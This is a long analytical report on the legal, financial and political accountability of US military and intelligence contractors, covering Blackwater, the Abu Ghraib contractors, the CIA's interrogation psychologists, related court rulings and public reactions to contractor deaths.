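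The Justice Department did not prosecute Blackwater itself over the shooting, and the State Department renewed the company's contract in 2008. The State Department decided against another renewal only after Iraq refused Blackwater an operating licence in January 2009. Victims and their families also sued the company, which settled most of their claims in 2010 on undisclosed terms.

### Which criminal law applied

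Iraqi courts could not try the guards. The Coalition Provisional Authority, which the United States set up to govern Iraq after the invasion, gave foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi legal process for acts they performed under their contracts. The authority revised and extended this rule, known as Order 17, the day before it handed power to an Iraqi government in June 2004. The United States could waive the immunity, but the rule stayed in force until January 2009, when a new security agreement between the two countries took effect.

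The main American law for prosecuting contractors was the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000. It lets federal prosecutors charge people who commit serious crimes abroad while working for or accompanying the armed forces. In 2003 the Act covered the Pentagon's contractors but not those of other departments. CACI's interrogators worked for the Army under an agreement that the Interior Department administered, so a defence lawyer could have argued that the Act did not apply to them. The Army had bought through Interior for speed, but this may also have made the interrogators harder to prosecute.

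In October 2004 Congress extended the Act to other agencies' contractors if their work "relates to supporting the mission" of the Pentagon overseas. The Blackwater guards argued that protecting diplomats supported the State Department's mission instead. The appeals court disagreed in 2017, partly because the guards had freed soldiers from that job. Its reasoning would help prosecutors in a similar case, but they would still have to prove a link to the Pentagon, which could be difficult where few American troops are present.

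Even when prosecutors may have jurisdiction over a suspect, they may lack the evidence to charge him. After drinking off duty on Christmas Eve 2006, a Blackwater guard shot and killed a bodyguard of Iraq's vice president in the Green Zone, the fortified government district of Baghdad. The company dismissed him and flew him home. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 without charging him.

Congress also tried to place contractors under military law. Until 2006, courts-martial could try civilians accompanying the armed forces only during a declared war, and Congress has not declared one since the Second World War. That year, Congress extended the law to "contingency operations", which included the war in Iraq. Commanders could then, in principle, charge a contractor as they would a soldier.

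The military has rarely used its power to court-martial contractors who accompany an armed force. In 2008 a court-martial convicted Alaa Mohammad Ali, an Iraqi-Canadian interpreter who had stabbed a colleague. The highest military appeals court upheld the conviction in 2012, but relied on the fact that Ali was not an American citizen. Supreme Court decisions from the 1950s and 1960s protect American civilians from courts-martial in peacetime, so an American contractor would have a stronger objection. It is also unclear whether a State Department guard "accompanies" an armed force.

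### Suing the contractors

Former detainees who could not get a prosecution tried to sue, but they first faced a defence based on the government's own immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many suits against the United States but excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. Although the exclusion does not mention contractors, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009) that it reflected a policy of keeping ordinary injury law off the battlefield. Federal law therefore overrode state-law claims against contractors integrated into combat activities under military command. The court voted two to one to dismiss all the claims against Titan and CACI. According to a statement on Common Dreams (2010), Judge Merrick Garland objected in his dissent to the "breadth of the protective cloak" around private contractors.

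*Saleh* did not protect contractors from every claim. The company that had taken over Titan's business paid $5.28 million in 2012 to settle a separate suit by 71 former prisoners from Abu Ghraib and other sites.

Another group of detainees sued CACI in Virginia in 2008, in *Al Shimari v. CACI*. They relied partly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for violations of international law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) reports that 16 years of litigation reduced their 20 claims to two, conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. According to Fortune (2024), the plaintiffs argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning. They did not say that the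 interrogators had beaten them.

A first trial in 2024 ended without a verdict. In November of that year, a second jury awarded each of the three remaining plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the plaintiffs, states in *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict Against* (2026) that theirs is the only lawsuit by victims of American torture after September 11 to reach trial.

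The federal appeals court for Virginia upheld the verdict in March 2026. The judges rejected CACI's claim to share the government's immunity because the company had never argued that the government authorised the specific acts at issue. They also rejected its complaint about state secrets, since the trial had revealed none and the company had still been able to contest the allegations. Courts can sometimes examine sensitive work if a judge lets the case proceed, but the judge in the missile defense whistleblower's case dismissed it because a trial might expose secrets.

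The plaintiffs still lost, for a reason unrelated to contracting. In June 2026, in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, the Supreme Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue for modern human rights violations under the Alien Tort Statute. The Court left open claims resembling three offences familiar in the eighteenth century, including piracy. The former detainees argued that CACI had acted like a pirate by seeking profit through cruelty without a government's authority. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) notes that the appeals court had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March. On August 28, the appeals court reversed the verdict and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case.

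The August ruling held that the law no longer gave the men a right to sue CACI for conspiring to torture prisoners, but it did not clear the company of doing so. The men have since asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'*. Unless they succeed, a foreigner tortured with a contractor's help will usually have to sue under state or foreign law.

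The Supreme Court had just made state-law claims easier to bring with its April 2026 decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, sued Fluor, which provided logistics at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. An Afghan employee of a Fluor subcontractor had built a bomb on the base and blown himself up in 2016, killing five people. Hencely, then a 20-year-old Army specialist, confronted the bomber and suffered permanent brain injuries. The Army mainly blamed Fluor. The company was supposed to keep the man in view outside his work site, but he had checked out tools he did not need and walked around the base alone for nearly an hour.

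The lower courts had dismissed Hencely's suit under a rule like the one in *Saleh*. The Supreme Court revived the suit 6–3. Justice Thomas used two examples from an earlier case about military equipment. If the government specifies that a helicopter's escape hatch must open outward, a state court cannot hold the manufacturer liable for failing to make it open inward. If the government orders an air conditioner without saying how to build it, the manufacturer can follow both the contract and state safety law. Fluor's contract was like the order for the air conditioner, because nobody had told the company to leave the bomber unsupervised.

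According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), *Hencely* also displaced the test from *Saleh*. A company can no longer defeat a state-law claim merely by showing that it worked under military command in a war zone. It has to show that the act in question was the military's own decision.

This probably comes too late for the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs. Their case was dismissed without prejudice, and that alone does not stop them from filing again. But their state-law claims dropped out years ago and the abuse took place in 2003, so time limits would be a serious obstacle. Future victims would have a better chance, though a judge might apply the law of the country where they were hurt.

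Justice Alito, dissenting, warned that these suits would also put the military on trial. The Army had vetted the bomber and approved him despite his past links to the Taliban, under a policy of hiring Afghans. Fluor will probably blame that decision, and its lawyers may demand sensitive documents and question commanders. Alito thought the Constitution kept state courts out of such matters. For accountability, however, such scrutiny of the military is partly an advantage, because a suit against a company may force officials to explain decisions for which nobody could sue them directly.

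Taxpayers may bear some of the cost. In *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), Bloomberg Law expected defense companies to reconsider how they price contracts. Congress could reverse the decision by giving contractors immunity, as it has done for atomic weapons testing.

### Would soldiers and officials have answered for more?

Abu Ghraib allows an unusually close comparison between soldiers and contractors because both worked in the same prison during the same months. Eleven soldiers were convicted, but no contractors were. However, most of those soldiers were guards or dog handlers, and photographs helped to identify several of them, while investigators mainly accused CACI's staff of encouraging or directing abuse. The soldier whose role was closest to the contractors' was Roman Krol, an Army interrogator who pleaded guilty to mistreating prisoners and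 received ten months in prison. A court-martial could try him because he was a soldier, whereas jurisdiction over a contractor could depend on which department had signed the contract. This difference is good evidence of an accountability gap in criminal law, at least as the law stood in 2003.

The Army punished senior officers much less severely than the guards, although all were public employees. The Army Inspector General's *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski* upheld an allegation of dereliction of duty against the general in charge of the military police, but not allegations that she had misled investigators or disobeyed an order. The Army demoted her to colonel. The commander of the intelligence brigade received a reprimand and a fine. Only one officer, Lieutenant Colonel Steven Jordan, faced a court-martial. It acquitted him of responsibility for the abuse, and a general later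 set aside his only conviction, for disobeying an order not to discuss the investigation.

The Blackwater guards convicted over Nisour Square were punished more severely than the US Marines who killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha in November 2005, although the guards killed fewer people. The guards spent years in prison before they were pardoned. Military prosecutors charged eight Marines over Haditha, four for the killings and four for the response to them. They dropped the charges against six, and a court-martial acquitted a seventh. The last, Staff Sergeant Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty in 2012 to negligent dereliction of duty and served no time in prison.

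Presidents can pardon soldiers as well as contractors, and Trump did both. In 2019 he pardoned two Army officers over killings in Afghanistan, one convicted of murder and the other awaiting trial.

These cases are notorious, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone faced charges after an ordinary shooting. Congressional investigators counted 195 incidents between 2005 and September 2007 in which Blackwater guards fired, and the guards fired first in more than 80% of them. Without a comparable count for soldiers guarding similar convoys, nobody can calculate the difference in prosecution rates needed for Volokh's argument.

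Contractors are more exposed to civil suits than the government is. Hencely could not sue the Army for approving the bomber. When CACI tried to make the United States pay its damages in *Al Shimari*, the courts held that the government was immune. If only Army interrogators had conspired with the guards, the three Iraqis would almost certainly have had no trial.

But under *Hencely*, a company is liable only if it departed from what the government ordered or authorised. If it hurts someone by doing what officials validly told it to do, the victim usually cannot sue either the company or the government. The victim would be in the same position if soldiers had followed the same orders, so contracting does not create this gap, but a suit against the contractor will not close it.

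### What the reforms changed

In September 2008 the United States, Iraq and 15 other countries endorsed the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had developed. It sets out what existing international law requires of the state that hires a private military contractor, the state where the contractor works and the state where it is based. It also recommends more than 70 good practices, such as checking a firm's past conduct and making sure some court has jurisdiction over its staff. More than 50 countries now support it.

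The Montreux Document creates no new legal duties, and no body can punish a government that ignores it. Its division of responsibility also depends on one state being able to step in if another fails. But in Iraq in 2003, the United States hired the contractors, was home to the companies and governed the country. Order 17 kept Iraqi courts from trying the contractors even after the occupation ended.

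The industry's International Code of Conduct followed in 2010, with 58 initial signatories. Companies that sign promise to limit the use of force, vet and train their staff, and report incidents. An association set up in Geneva in 2013 certifies and monitors its members and handles complaints. Companies, governments and civil society groups control it jointly. This system comes closer to accountability than the Montreux Document because the association can ask a company for an explanation, judge it, and suspend or expel it.

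Expulsion from the association harms a company only if its customers care about membership. The State Department requires membership under its main contract for protective security, which gives the code some force with the companies that guard American diplomats. Other customers can hire companies that aren't members. The association also has power only over companies, not individual guards, so it cannot replace a prosecutor.

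The Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, versions of which members of Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2010, would let the Justice Department prosecute any federal agency's contractors for listed serious crimes abroad, even if their work did not support the Pentagon. The House had passed a similar bill by 389 votes to 30 within weeks of the Nisour Square killings, but the Senate did not pass it. Later versions stalled partly over how to treat intelligence work, and Congress does not appear to have enacted any of them.

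The Act would spare prosecutors the argument over jurisdiction that the Blackwater guards pursued through the 2017 appeal. It would not have protected the evidence that State Department investigators compromised within hours of the shooting. The earlier versions also called for FBI teams to investigate contractors' crimes abroad, which might have helped the case more than the wider jurisdiction.

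## Intelligence agencies that rely on contractor staff

The courts-martial over Abu Ghraib let outsiders compare what happened to soldiers and to contractors. It is much harder for outsiders to make that comparison at intelligence agencies, because the agencies keep most of their own employees' work secret too. Contractors at these agencies often work alongside officials, doing the same analysis, collection and technical work.

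### How contractors joined the staff

American intelligence agencies shrank during the 1990s and suddenly needed more people after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A new analyst or case officer takes a long time to train, so the agencies hired contractors, many of them former employees. The fullest public account is *Conference Call with Dr. Ronald Sanders* (2008), a press briefing by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Sanders, the office's head of personnel, compared the contractors to military reserves.

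Congress's limits on civilian staff also encouraged agencies to use contractors, as staffing caps had elsewhere in government. A retired officer who returned as an employee had his salary reduced by the amount of his pension, while one who returned as a contractor received his full pay and pension. The agencies had begun to remove these incentives by 2008.

Intelligence agencies use the term "core contract personnel" for contractors who add to an agency's own staff, but not for those who build satellites, serve food or guard buildings. In fiscal year 2007, 27% of core contractors supported collection and operations, 22% information technology and 19% analysis. Another 19% did administrative work such as processing travel vouchers. Nearly three-quarters of core contractors worked on government premises.

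Sanders said none of the contractors performed inherently governmental functions, the work that American rules reserve for officials. But he called the official definition of such functions "very narrow" and acknowledged that most people would probably include analysis and collection.

### How many there are

For years, the agencies did not know how many contractors they had. In 2006, former officials said that most agencies lacked even approximate counts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Agencies Outsourcing to Fill Key Jobs*. Several officials believed that the number of CIA contractors had nearly doubled in five years and exceeded the agency's roughly 17,500 full-time staff. Government Executive's *The Contractor Conundrum* (2007) reports that ODNI ordered an inventory in 2006 but would not publish even a percentage, because readers could have used it to work out the size of the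 whole workforce.

In 2008 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced that core contractors made up 27% of the intelligence workforce in fiscal 2007. ODNI official Ronald Sanders would not say how many contractors there were, but he confirmed that the agencies had about 100,000 government employees. That implies about 37,000 contractors, close to the 36,000 reported in the Los Angeles Times article *27% of U.S. spy work is outsourced*. The count covers only people paid from the National Intelligence Program, so it leaves out contractors paid from a separate military intelligence budget. Nobody had collected comparable figures before 2006, so the count also cannot be used to measure how much contracting grew after 2001.

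The inventory offers little evidence that contractors save money. ODNI estimated that a core contractor cost $207,000 a year on average and a civilian employee $125,000, including the employee's pension and health care in retirement. According to the agencies, only about 10% of their contractors were used because they were cost-effective.

Dana Priest and William Arkin estimated in the Washington Post's 2010 series *Top Secret America* that 854,000 people held top-secret clearances, including 265,000 contractors. The contractor estimate is much larger than ODNI's figure but does not contradict it, because the Post counted cleared people across the government, whatever their jobs. An official report on clearances listed about 483,000 contractors approved for top-secret information in 2012, but many of them did not work for intelligence agencies either.

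A familiar claim is that contractors receive 70% of the intelligence budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* traces it to a slide presentation from 2006 or 2007 attributed to the senior procurement executive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, repeats press reports that the 70% came to more than $34 billion in fiscal 2007. But the government put that year's national intelligence budget at $43.5 billion, so 70% would be only about $30 billion.

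Even if the 70% figure is right, it measures spending, which Sanders said included computers, rent, heat and electricity. It is reasonable evidence that the agencies depend on industry, but very poor evidence that contractors do 70% of the spying. One satellite can cost as much as thousands of analysts, and buying it from a company does not put the company's staff in charge of any intelligence judgement.

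### Why Congress could not rely on the inventories

GAO's *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014) tested the figures that ODNI gave Congress. It examined eight civilian bodies: the CIA, ODNI, the FBI, and the intelligence offices of the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury. It did not cover the military agencies, including the NSA. GAO had planned to check five years of data, but some agencies could not find their older submissions or said that retrieving the paperwork would take too long, so GAO compared 287 records from fiscal 2010 and 2011 with the contracts behind them.

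About a fifth of the records misstated costs by more than 10%, and GAO could not verify the number of contractors in 37% of them. The agencies also counted contractors differently. One reported 16 full-time contractors on a contract, but another agency's method would have given 27.

The reasons agencies gave for using contractors were also unreliable. Agencies had marked 102 of the records "unique expertise", meaning no government employee could supply the skill. GAO found no evidence of this in 81 of them. ODNI had used the label for contracts to run workshops and produce financial statements. Yet it told Congress that 57% of core contractors across all the agencies were used for their unique expertise, almost the same share that Sanders had given reporters in 2008.

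ODNI also told Congress that the eight agencies had cut their core contractors by about 30% between fiscal 2009 and 2011. GAO concluded that a significant part of this reduction came from new definitions and better data systems. One agency had stopped counting its computer help-desk staff. ODNI did not properly explain these changes, so legislators could not tell how much the agencies had reduced their use of contractors. They also could not find out how many contractors did each kind of work, because ODNI reported which budget paid for a contract instead of what the contractors did.

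ODNI was reporting to legislators who could see classified figures, so secrecy does not explain this failure. An agency can count its own employees from its payroll, but it may buy a contractor's work at a fixed price without knowing how many people do it. Contracting therefore deprived Congress of information it would probably have had about public staff. ODNI generally agreed with GAO's recommendations for improving the data.

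### The CIA's interrogation contractors

The best-documented case of contractors doing sensitive intelligence work is the CIA's detention and interrogation program, which held at least 119 people between 2002 and 2008. Two contract psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, devised its coercive methods, including waterboarding. They had worked at an Air Force school that prepares American personnel for capture. Neither had been an interrogator or had specialist knowledge of al-Qaeda, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

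The psychologists interrogated some of the CIA's most important prisoners themselves. They also judged whether prisoners, including some they were interrogating, were mentally fit for more of the same treatment, and assessed how well the program worked. The committee concluded that the psychologists had performed inherently governmental functions, such as acting as the CIA's liaison with foreign intelligence services. In 2008, the year Sanders said no contractor did such work, contractors made up 85% of the workforce in the CIA unit that ran detention and interrogation.

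Mitchell and Jessen formed a company in 2005, and the CIA soon outsourced almost all of the program to it. According to a letter from CIA director Leon Panetta quoted by Vice, the company supplied interrogation, facilities, training and security teams for renditions, the secret transfers of prisoners between countries. The contract would have been worth more than $180 million if the CIA had used every option. The company had received $81 million by the time the CIA ended the contract in 2009. Earlier that year, the agency had decided to extend the contract for a final year on a smaller scale, according to CIA briefing notes.

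In 2007 the CIA also agreed to protect the company and its employees from legal liability. The agreement covered up to $5 million in legal costs through 2021, including those from criminal investigations, according to HuffPost's *Architects Of CIA Torture Program Raked In $81 Million, Report Reveals*. The company had claimed about $1.1 million of this by 2014. A new agreement in 2011 covered the two psychologists personally, according to the ACLU's *James Mitchell, Bruce Jessen, and Mitchell, Jessen and Associates Indemnification Agreement*.

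NALFA's *CIA Agreed to Pay Legal Fees for Two Private Contractors* describes the CIA's indemnity for two contract psychologists as more generous than its treatment of its own officers, who at the time paid half the premiums for their legal insurance. But when someone sues a federal employee for an injury caused by official work, the government can usually take the employee's place as defendant. Contractors lacked this protection, so the indemnity may have given the psychologists roughly the security that officers already had.

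The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA never credibly studied whether its interrogation methods worked. Officers who helped run the program wrote some of the internal assessments, and contractors who profited from it wrote others. After the agency's inspector general recommended a proper review, the CIA asked two outsiders to examine the program. One relied heavily on information from the program's staff and called the program a "great success". The other concluded that nobody could objectively measure whether the methods worked.

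The committee's Republican minority called the report biased and objected that committee staff had not interviewed key witnesses, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The committee said this was because a criminal investigation had put those witnesses in legal jeopardy, and it used interviews the inspector general had already conducted. The minority's complaint bears more on whether the methods produced useful intelligence than on the payment and staffing figures, which come from CIA records.

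### What contracting added to the secrecy

Defenders of contracting argue that secrecy protects public employees as well as contractors, and much of the CIA case supports them. The agency told the Senate committee's leaders about the coercive methods only after it had used them, and told its inspector general about the program only after a prisoner had died. A 1984 law lets the CIA exclude most of its operational files from FOIA searches, with an exception for certain investigations of wrongdoing. These rules apply whether an officer or a contractor wrote the files.

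CIA officers also escaped punishment. In November 2002 a prisoner named Gul Rahman, half naked and chained to a concrete floor, died of suspected hypothermia at a site where the CIA had put an inexperienced junior officer in charge. The agency's leaders overruled a recommendation to hold an officer accountable. A federal prosecutor, John Durham, later reviewed the CIA's treatment of about 100 prisoners, including Rahman. The Justice Department closed the last of these cases in 2012 without charging anyone.

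American courts have convicted only one person of abusing a prisoner while working for the CIA after September 11, and he was a contractor, David Passaro. He beat Abdul Wali, an Afghan prisoner who died in 2003. A North Carolina jury convicted Passaro of assault in 2006, and the judge sentenced him to more than eight years in prison but later shortened the sentence. Passaro worked at an Army base outside the secret prison program, and a single conviction is weak evidence of the usual odds of punishment. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence contractors are less likely than officers to be punished.

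Contracting added a financial motive for keeping the program going. Officers who had approved the methods had their own reasons to defend them, but the contractors' company would lose its main source of income if the program closed. Outsourcing also left the unit with few staff officers who could judge the contractors' work.

Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent who had questioned Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first prisoner, told Frontline's *How the CIA Outsourced Torture* that the most troubling practices came from the decision to give key responsibilities to outsiders. His claim is only partly convincing, because untrained CIA officers at the site where Rahman died used harsh methods that nobody had approved.

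### The lawsuit against the psychologists

Contracting also made it easier for prisoners to sue. CBS News reported that CIA officers' identities are classified, but the psychologists were publicly known and attracted some of the earliest scrutiny. In 2015 the ACLU sued them in Washington state, where they had run their company, on behalf of Rahman's family and two former prisoners, Suleiman Abdullah Salim and Mohamed Ahmed Ben Soud.

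Earlier suits had failed because the government said they would expose state secrets. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake, lost his case against the agency's former director on those grounds. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted 6–5 to dismiss a suit against a private company on the same grounds. The company, Jeppesen Dataplan, was a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping to arrange rendition flights. By the time of *Salim v. Mitchell*, however, the Senate had published its findings, and the government did not ask the judge to dismiss the whole case.

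Mitchell and Jessen had to answer the prisoners' lawyers under oath. They testified that they had wanted to stop waterboarding Abu Zubaydah but that CIA officials had pressed them to continue. Jose Rodriguez, a former head of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, and John Rizzo, a former top CIA lawyer, also gave sworn testimony. The suit also produced documents, including the government's copy of the indemnity agreement, which the ACLU has published. This case against two contractors made former officials explain their decisions, which suits against the government had not done.

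The government still limited the case by using the state secrets privilege to prevent testimony from other officials, including Gina Haspel, who later became CIA director. The parties settled on confidential terms in August 2017, shortly before the trial. The psychologists acknowledged helping the CIA develop a program that used coercive methods, but denied responsibility for what happened to the three men. No court decided whether they were liable, and the public does not know whether the CIA's indemnity covered any of the settlement.

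A similar case would be much harder to bring now, because Salim and the others relied on the Alien Tort Statute, which the Supreme Court restricted in *Cisco* in 2026. In another case, Abu Zubaydah wanted the psychologists to testify for a Polish investigation into a secret CIA prison, but the Court let the government keep them silent (*United States v. Zubaydah*, 2022). It reasoned that they had been so central to the program that if they confirmed the prison's location, it would amount to the CIA confirming it.

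### Vetting and dependence

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave journalists many secret documents. Another private company, USIS, had done his most recent background check. The Justice Department later joined a False Claims Act suit alleging that USIS had passed off at least 665,000 unfinished checks as complete, and the company settled in 2015.

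Snowden's case shows that the NSA depended on outside technicians to run its networks, and that a person doing apparently routine computer work could reach some of the agency's most sensitive files. It is weaker evidence that contractors are less trustworthy than public employees, because the CIA had earlier employed him directly, and Chelsea Manning was a soldier when she leaked hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010.

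### Which intelligence work should stay in government

In a 2008 article, *We Can't Spy … If We Can't Buy!*, legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued that secrecy makes intelligence contractors hard to oversee, that private employees have different incentives from public ones, and that governments have not settled which functions are inherently governmental. He focused on powers that are legitimate only if a publicly accountable body uses them, rather than on perfecting the definition of "inherently governmental." On this view, a government should not outsource work that gives people wide discretion to coerce or spy on others in secret.

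Interrogation and rendition clearly fall on the government's side of Chesterman's line, while building a satellite does not. Analysis is harder to place because, although an analyst coerces nobody, her assessment may determine whom the agency watches or captures. Running a computer network seems safe to outsource unless the technician can read everything on it.

The CIA's record is the main difficulty for Chesterman's approach. Reserving interrogation for officers would have removed the company's financial interest, but officers who broke the rules rarely faced consequences. The rule would also have left Salim with no private defendant to sue. It makes most sense if a government also holds its own staff to their duties.

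In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a ban on contractors carrying out CIA interrogations (Federation of American Scientists, 2008), but the bill containing it never became law. The following year Congress prohibited contractors from interrogating the Pentagon's prisoners but allowed short waivers for national security. CIA Director Leon Panetta ended his agency's interrogation contracts by his own order, which a later director could reverse.

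## Do voters and legislators hold anyone responsible?

Congress banned contract interrogators at the Pentagon five years after the photographs from Abu Ghraib appeared. Political accountability often takes this long because people first have to find out what a contractor did, care about it, and blame an official they can remove or embarrass. The legislature then needs the power and the will to act. In the United States, contracting seems to do the most damage by limiting what the public finds out and what Congress can control. There is much less evidence that using contractors makes people stop caring or stop blaming politicians.

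### What people find out

The political scientists Deborah Avant and Lee Sigelman made the most direct attempt to test these effects. *Private Security and Democracy* (2010), their study of the Iraq war, compares private forces with soldiers on three features of democracy: constitutional checks, transparency and public consent. They looked at Congress's role, counted newspaper articles, ran an experiment on reactions to deaths and interviewed ten people.

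The press covered soldiers far more than contractors. From the start of the war to March 2007, the New York Times published 47 articles that mentioned American soldiers or troops for every one that mentioned contractors, mercenaries or private security firms, according to Avant in *The Mercenary Debate* (The American Interest, 2009). That was despite heavy coverage of the four Blackwater employees killed in Fallujah in 2004 and of CACI and Titan at Abu Ghraib. *Dead Contractors* (Schooner and Swan, 2012) reports a ratio of 27 to one in a St. Louis newspaper.

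Deaths are a fairer benchmark for these ratios than headcount. Contractors were about as numerous as troops, but most did support work, and reporters naturally follow the fighting. Between 2004 and 2007, contractors accounted for 27% of the recorded American and contractor deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, or roughly one for every three soldiers. Their share of the coverage was far smaller. But the count included any article that mentioned troops, even one about strategy or an election, so it does not show how much attention each death received.

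Nine of the ten people Avant and Sigelman interviewed asked unprompted whether what they had heard about contractors in Iraq was true. They were especially surprised that many of the contractors were not American. Ten people are too few to represent a country, but their surprise is consistent with the press count.

The armed forces routinely publish their casualties, which gives journalists a reason to write about them, but contractors' deaths are not announced in this way. The NewsHour, a public television news programme, honoured dead soldiers by name, while the names of most dead contractors never became public.

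### How many contractors died

The best official figures on contractor deaths come from insurance claims. The Defense Base Act of 1941 covers people who work overseas under US government contracts, including foreigners and subcontractors' staff. Employers must report deaths to the Labor Department within ten days of learning of them.

Using these claims, Schooner and Swan counted 2,655 contractor deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and 2011, compared with 6,323 American troop deaths. Contractors' share of these deaths rose from 4% in 2003 to nearly half in 2010 and 2011. In Iraq, 277 contractors and 262 soldiers died between 2009 and 2011. This is partly because troops withdrew while contractors stayed.

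The true number of deaths is probably higher. A death enters the database only if someone files a claim, and many foreign workers' families do not know they can. Language and literacy are further obstacles. The Labor Department's inspector general estimated that 68% of employers reported injuries late. The Act also leaves out people working under grants. Until about 2009, researchers had to use FOIA to get the yearly figures.

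In 2008 Congress told the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID to track how many of their contractors died or were wounded. The Pentagon's tracking system could record these casualties, but GAO found in 2011 that companies did not routinely enter them. State and USAID collected figures but relied on the firms to report them.

Brown University's Costs of War project now estimates that more than 8,000 contractors have died in the wars after September 11, compared with just over 7,000 American service members. It relies on an estimate because it believes that many foreign contractors' deaths went unreported. The official count of contractor deaths was 2,933 at the end of 2012, according to the anthropologist Catherine Lutz, who helped found the project. One of the project's researchers wrote in Common Dreams that official sources had been so poor that she turned to a blog by a wounded contractor's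 wife, who searched Google every day for reports of deaths.

The two totals cover different periods, so the gap between them does not measure under-reporting. Some of the people counted also did not die in attacks. GAO examined 213 insurance claims and found that about half the deaths had other causes, such as illness. But the military also counts accidental deaths, which made up more than a fifth of its deaths in Iraq.

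The uncertainty is an accountability gap in the strict sense, because the government has to explain a soldier's death to the public, whereas the death of a contractor doing the same job may be recorded only in an insurance claim. The government could close this gap without giving up contractors by publishing both kinds of death in the same way.

### Whether people care

If voters see contractors as people who took a risk for money, they may mind less when one dies. Schooner and Swan suspected that this made wars look less deadly than they were. They drew on decades of research showing that public support for a war tends to fall as military deaths rise, and argued that contractors were dying in soldiers' place without affecting public opinion. They did not claim that the Pentagon had planned this.

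In Avant and Sigelman's experiment, by contrast, participants who learned of deaths in Iraq felt just as sad and angry about private security workers as about soldiers, Avant said in UCI News' *Guns for hire* (2007). Both kinds of death also had nearly the same effect on their support for the war. Participants thought contractors worked mainly for money and soldiers mainly out of patriotism. But many assumed that anyone who volunteered for such an unpopular war must be desperate, which may explain why the contractors' financial motive did not reduce their sympathy.

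The interviews were slightly more mixed. One of the ten interviewees felt better about the deaths because the dead were contractors. Others said something similar at first but changed their minds as they talked. Nationality did not seem to matter to them either.

Schooner and Swan doubted this, particularly for foreign contractors. In fiscal 2010, fewer than a quarter of the roughly 200,000 contractors in the two wars were American. Earlier research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, had found that Americans generally did not withdraw support from a war after high-profile civilian deaths. Schooner and Swan inferred that foreign contractors' deaths would have little effect too. But a foreign driver who dies delivering American fuel, unlike a bystander, is working for the United States, and the experiment's questions were directly about such workers.

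Avant's public accounts of the experiment give no sample size or margin of error, so "nearly identical" could still mean a modest difference. Participants also learned something that most of them would never have heard otherwise, and their reactions might fade faster without the funerals, local news stories and official tributes that follow a soldier's death. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about public feeling than Michaels's example of the Gaza bombing.

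Hiding contractor deaths may also help a president less than the theory implies. Support for a war depends on casualties, but also on what people think is at stake, whether they expect to win and what political leaders tell them. The Bush administration used a huge number of contractors in Iraq, yet support for the war declined much as it had in Korea and Vietnam. It might have fallen faster if soldiers had done all the work, but there is no way to test this.

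### Whom they blame

A politician might hope that people will blame the company when a contractor fails. *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?* (Johnson, Geva and Meier, 2019) tested this with a survey experiment in which participants considered a failed mission to protect an American diplomat abroad, carried out by either regular or private military personnel.

Using a private company did not protect the politicians from blame. It could make people think worse of how the mission was performed, which in turn could increase blame. Johnson and colleagues say only that contracting "perhaps" increases blame, so their result is stronger evidence that contracting fails to shield politicians than that it makes blame worse. They suggest that the public regards private companies as inferior providers and holds politicians responsible, directly or indirectly, for choosing them.

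A separate, nationally representative survey, reported in *Public Attitudes toward Private Military Companies*, helps explain that reaction. People who thought these companies were driven by profit, or were unaccountable, were less willing to see the government use them, particularly in combat. People who thought the companies saved money were more willing, in combat and elsewhere. The survey shows an association between beliefs and support, which is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide.

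Participants in the blame experiment were told who had carried out the mission, and the victim was an American official. Voters often don't know who the contractor is or which foreigner was hurt. The experiment also measured opinions, whereas in an election voters must weigh a contractor's conduct against taxes, jobs and other issues.

But voters do not reliably punish politicians for what soldiers do, either. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld offered to resign over Abu Ghraib, where soldiers committed most of the abuse. President Bush refused, and won re-election about six months after the photographs appeared. So if no politician loses an election over a contractor's abuse, that alone is poor evidence that outsourcing stopped voters from holding politicians responsible.

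### What Congress can control

Contractors weaken some of the ways Congress supervises a war more than others. Congress sets the size of each armed service every year and funds soldiers' pay separately. Money for contractors mostly comes from broad operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for fuel and repairs. Congress can cut those accounts or forbid particular uses of the money, but legislators cannot find the number of contractors in the budget as they can the number of soldiers.

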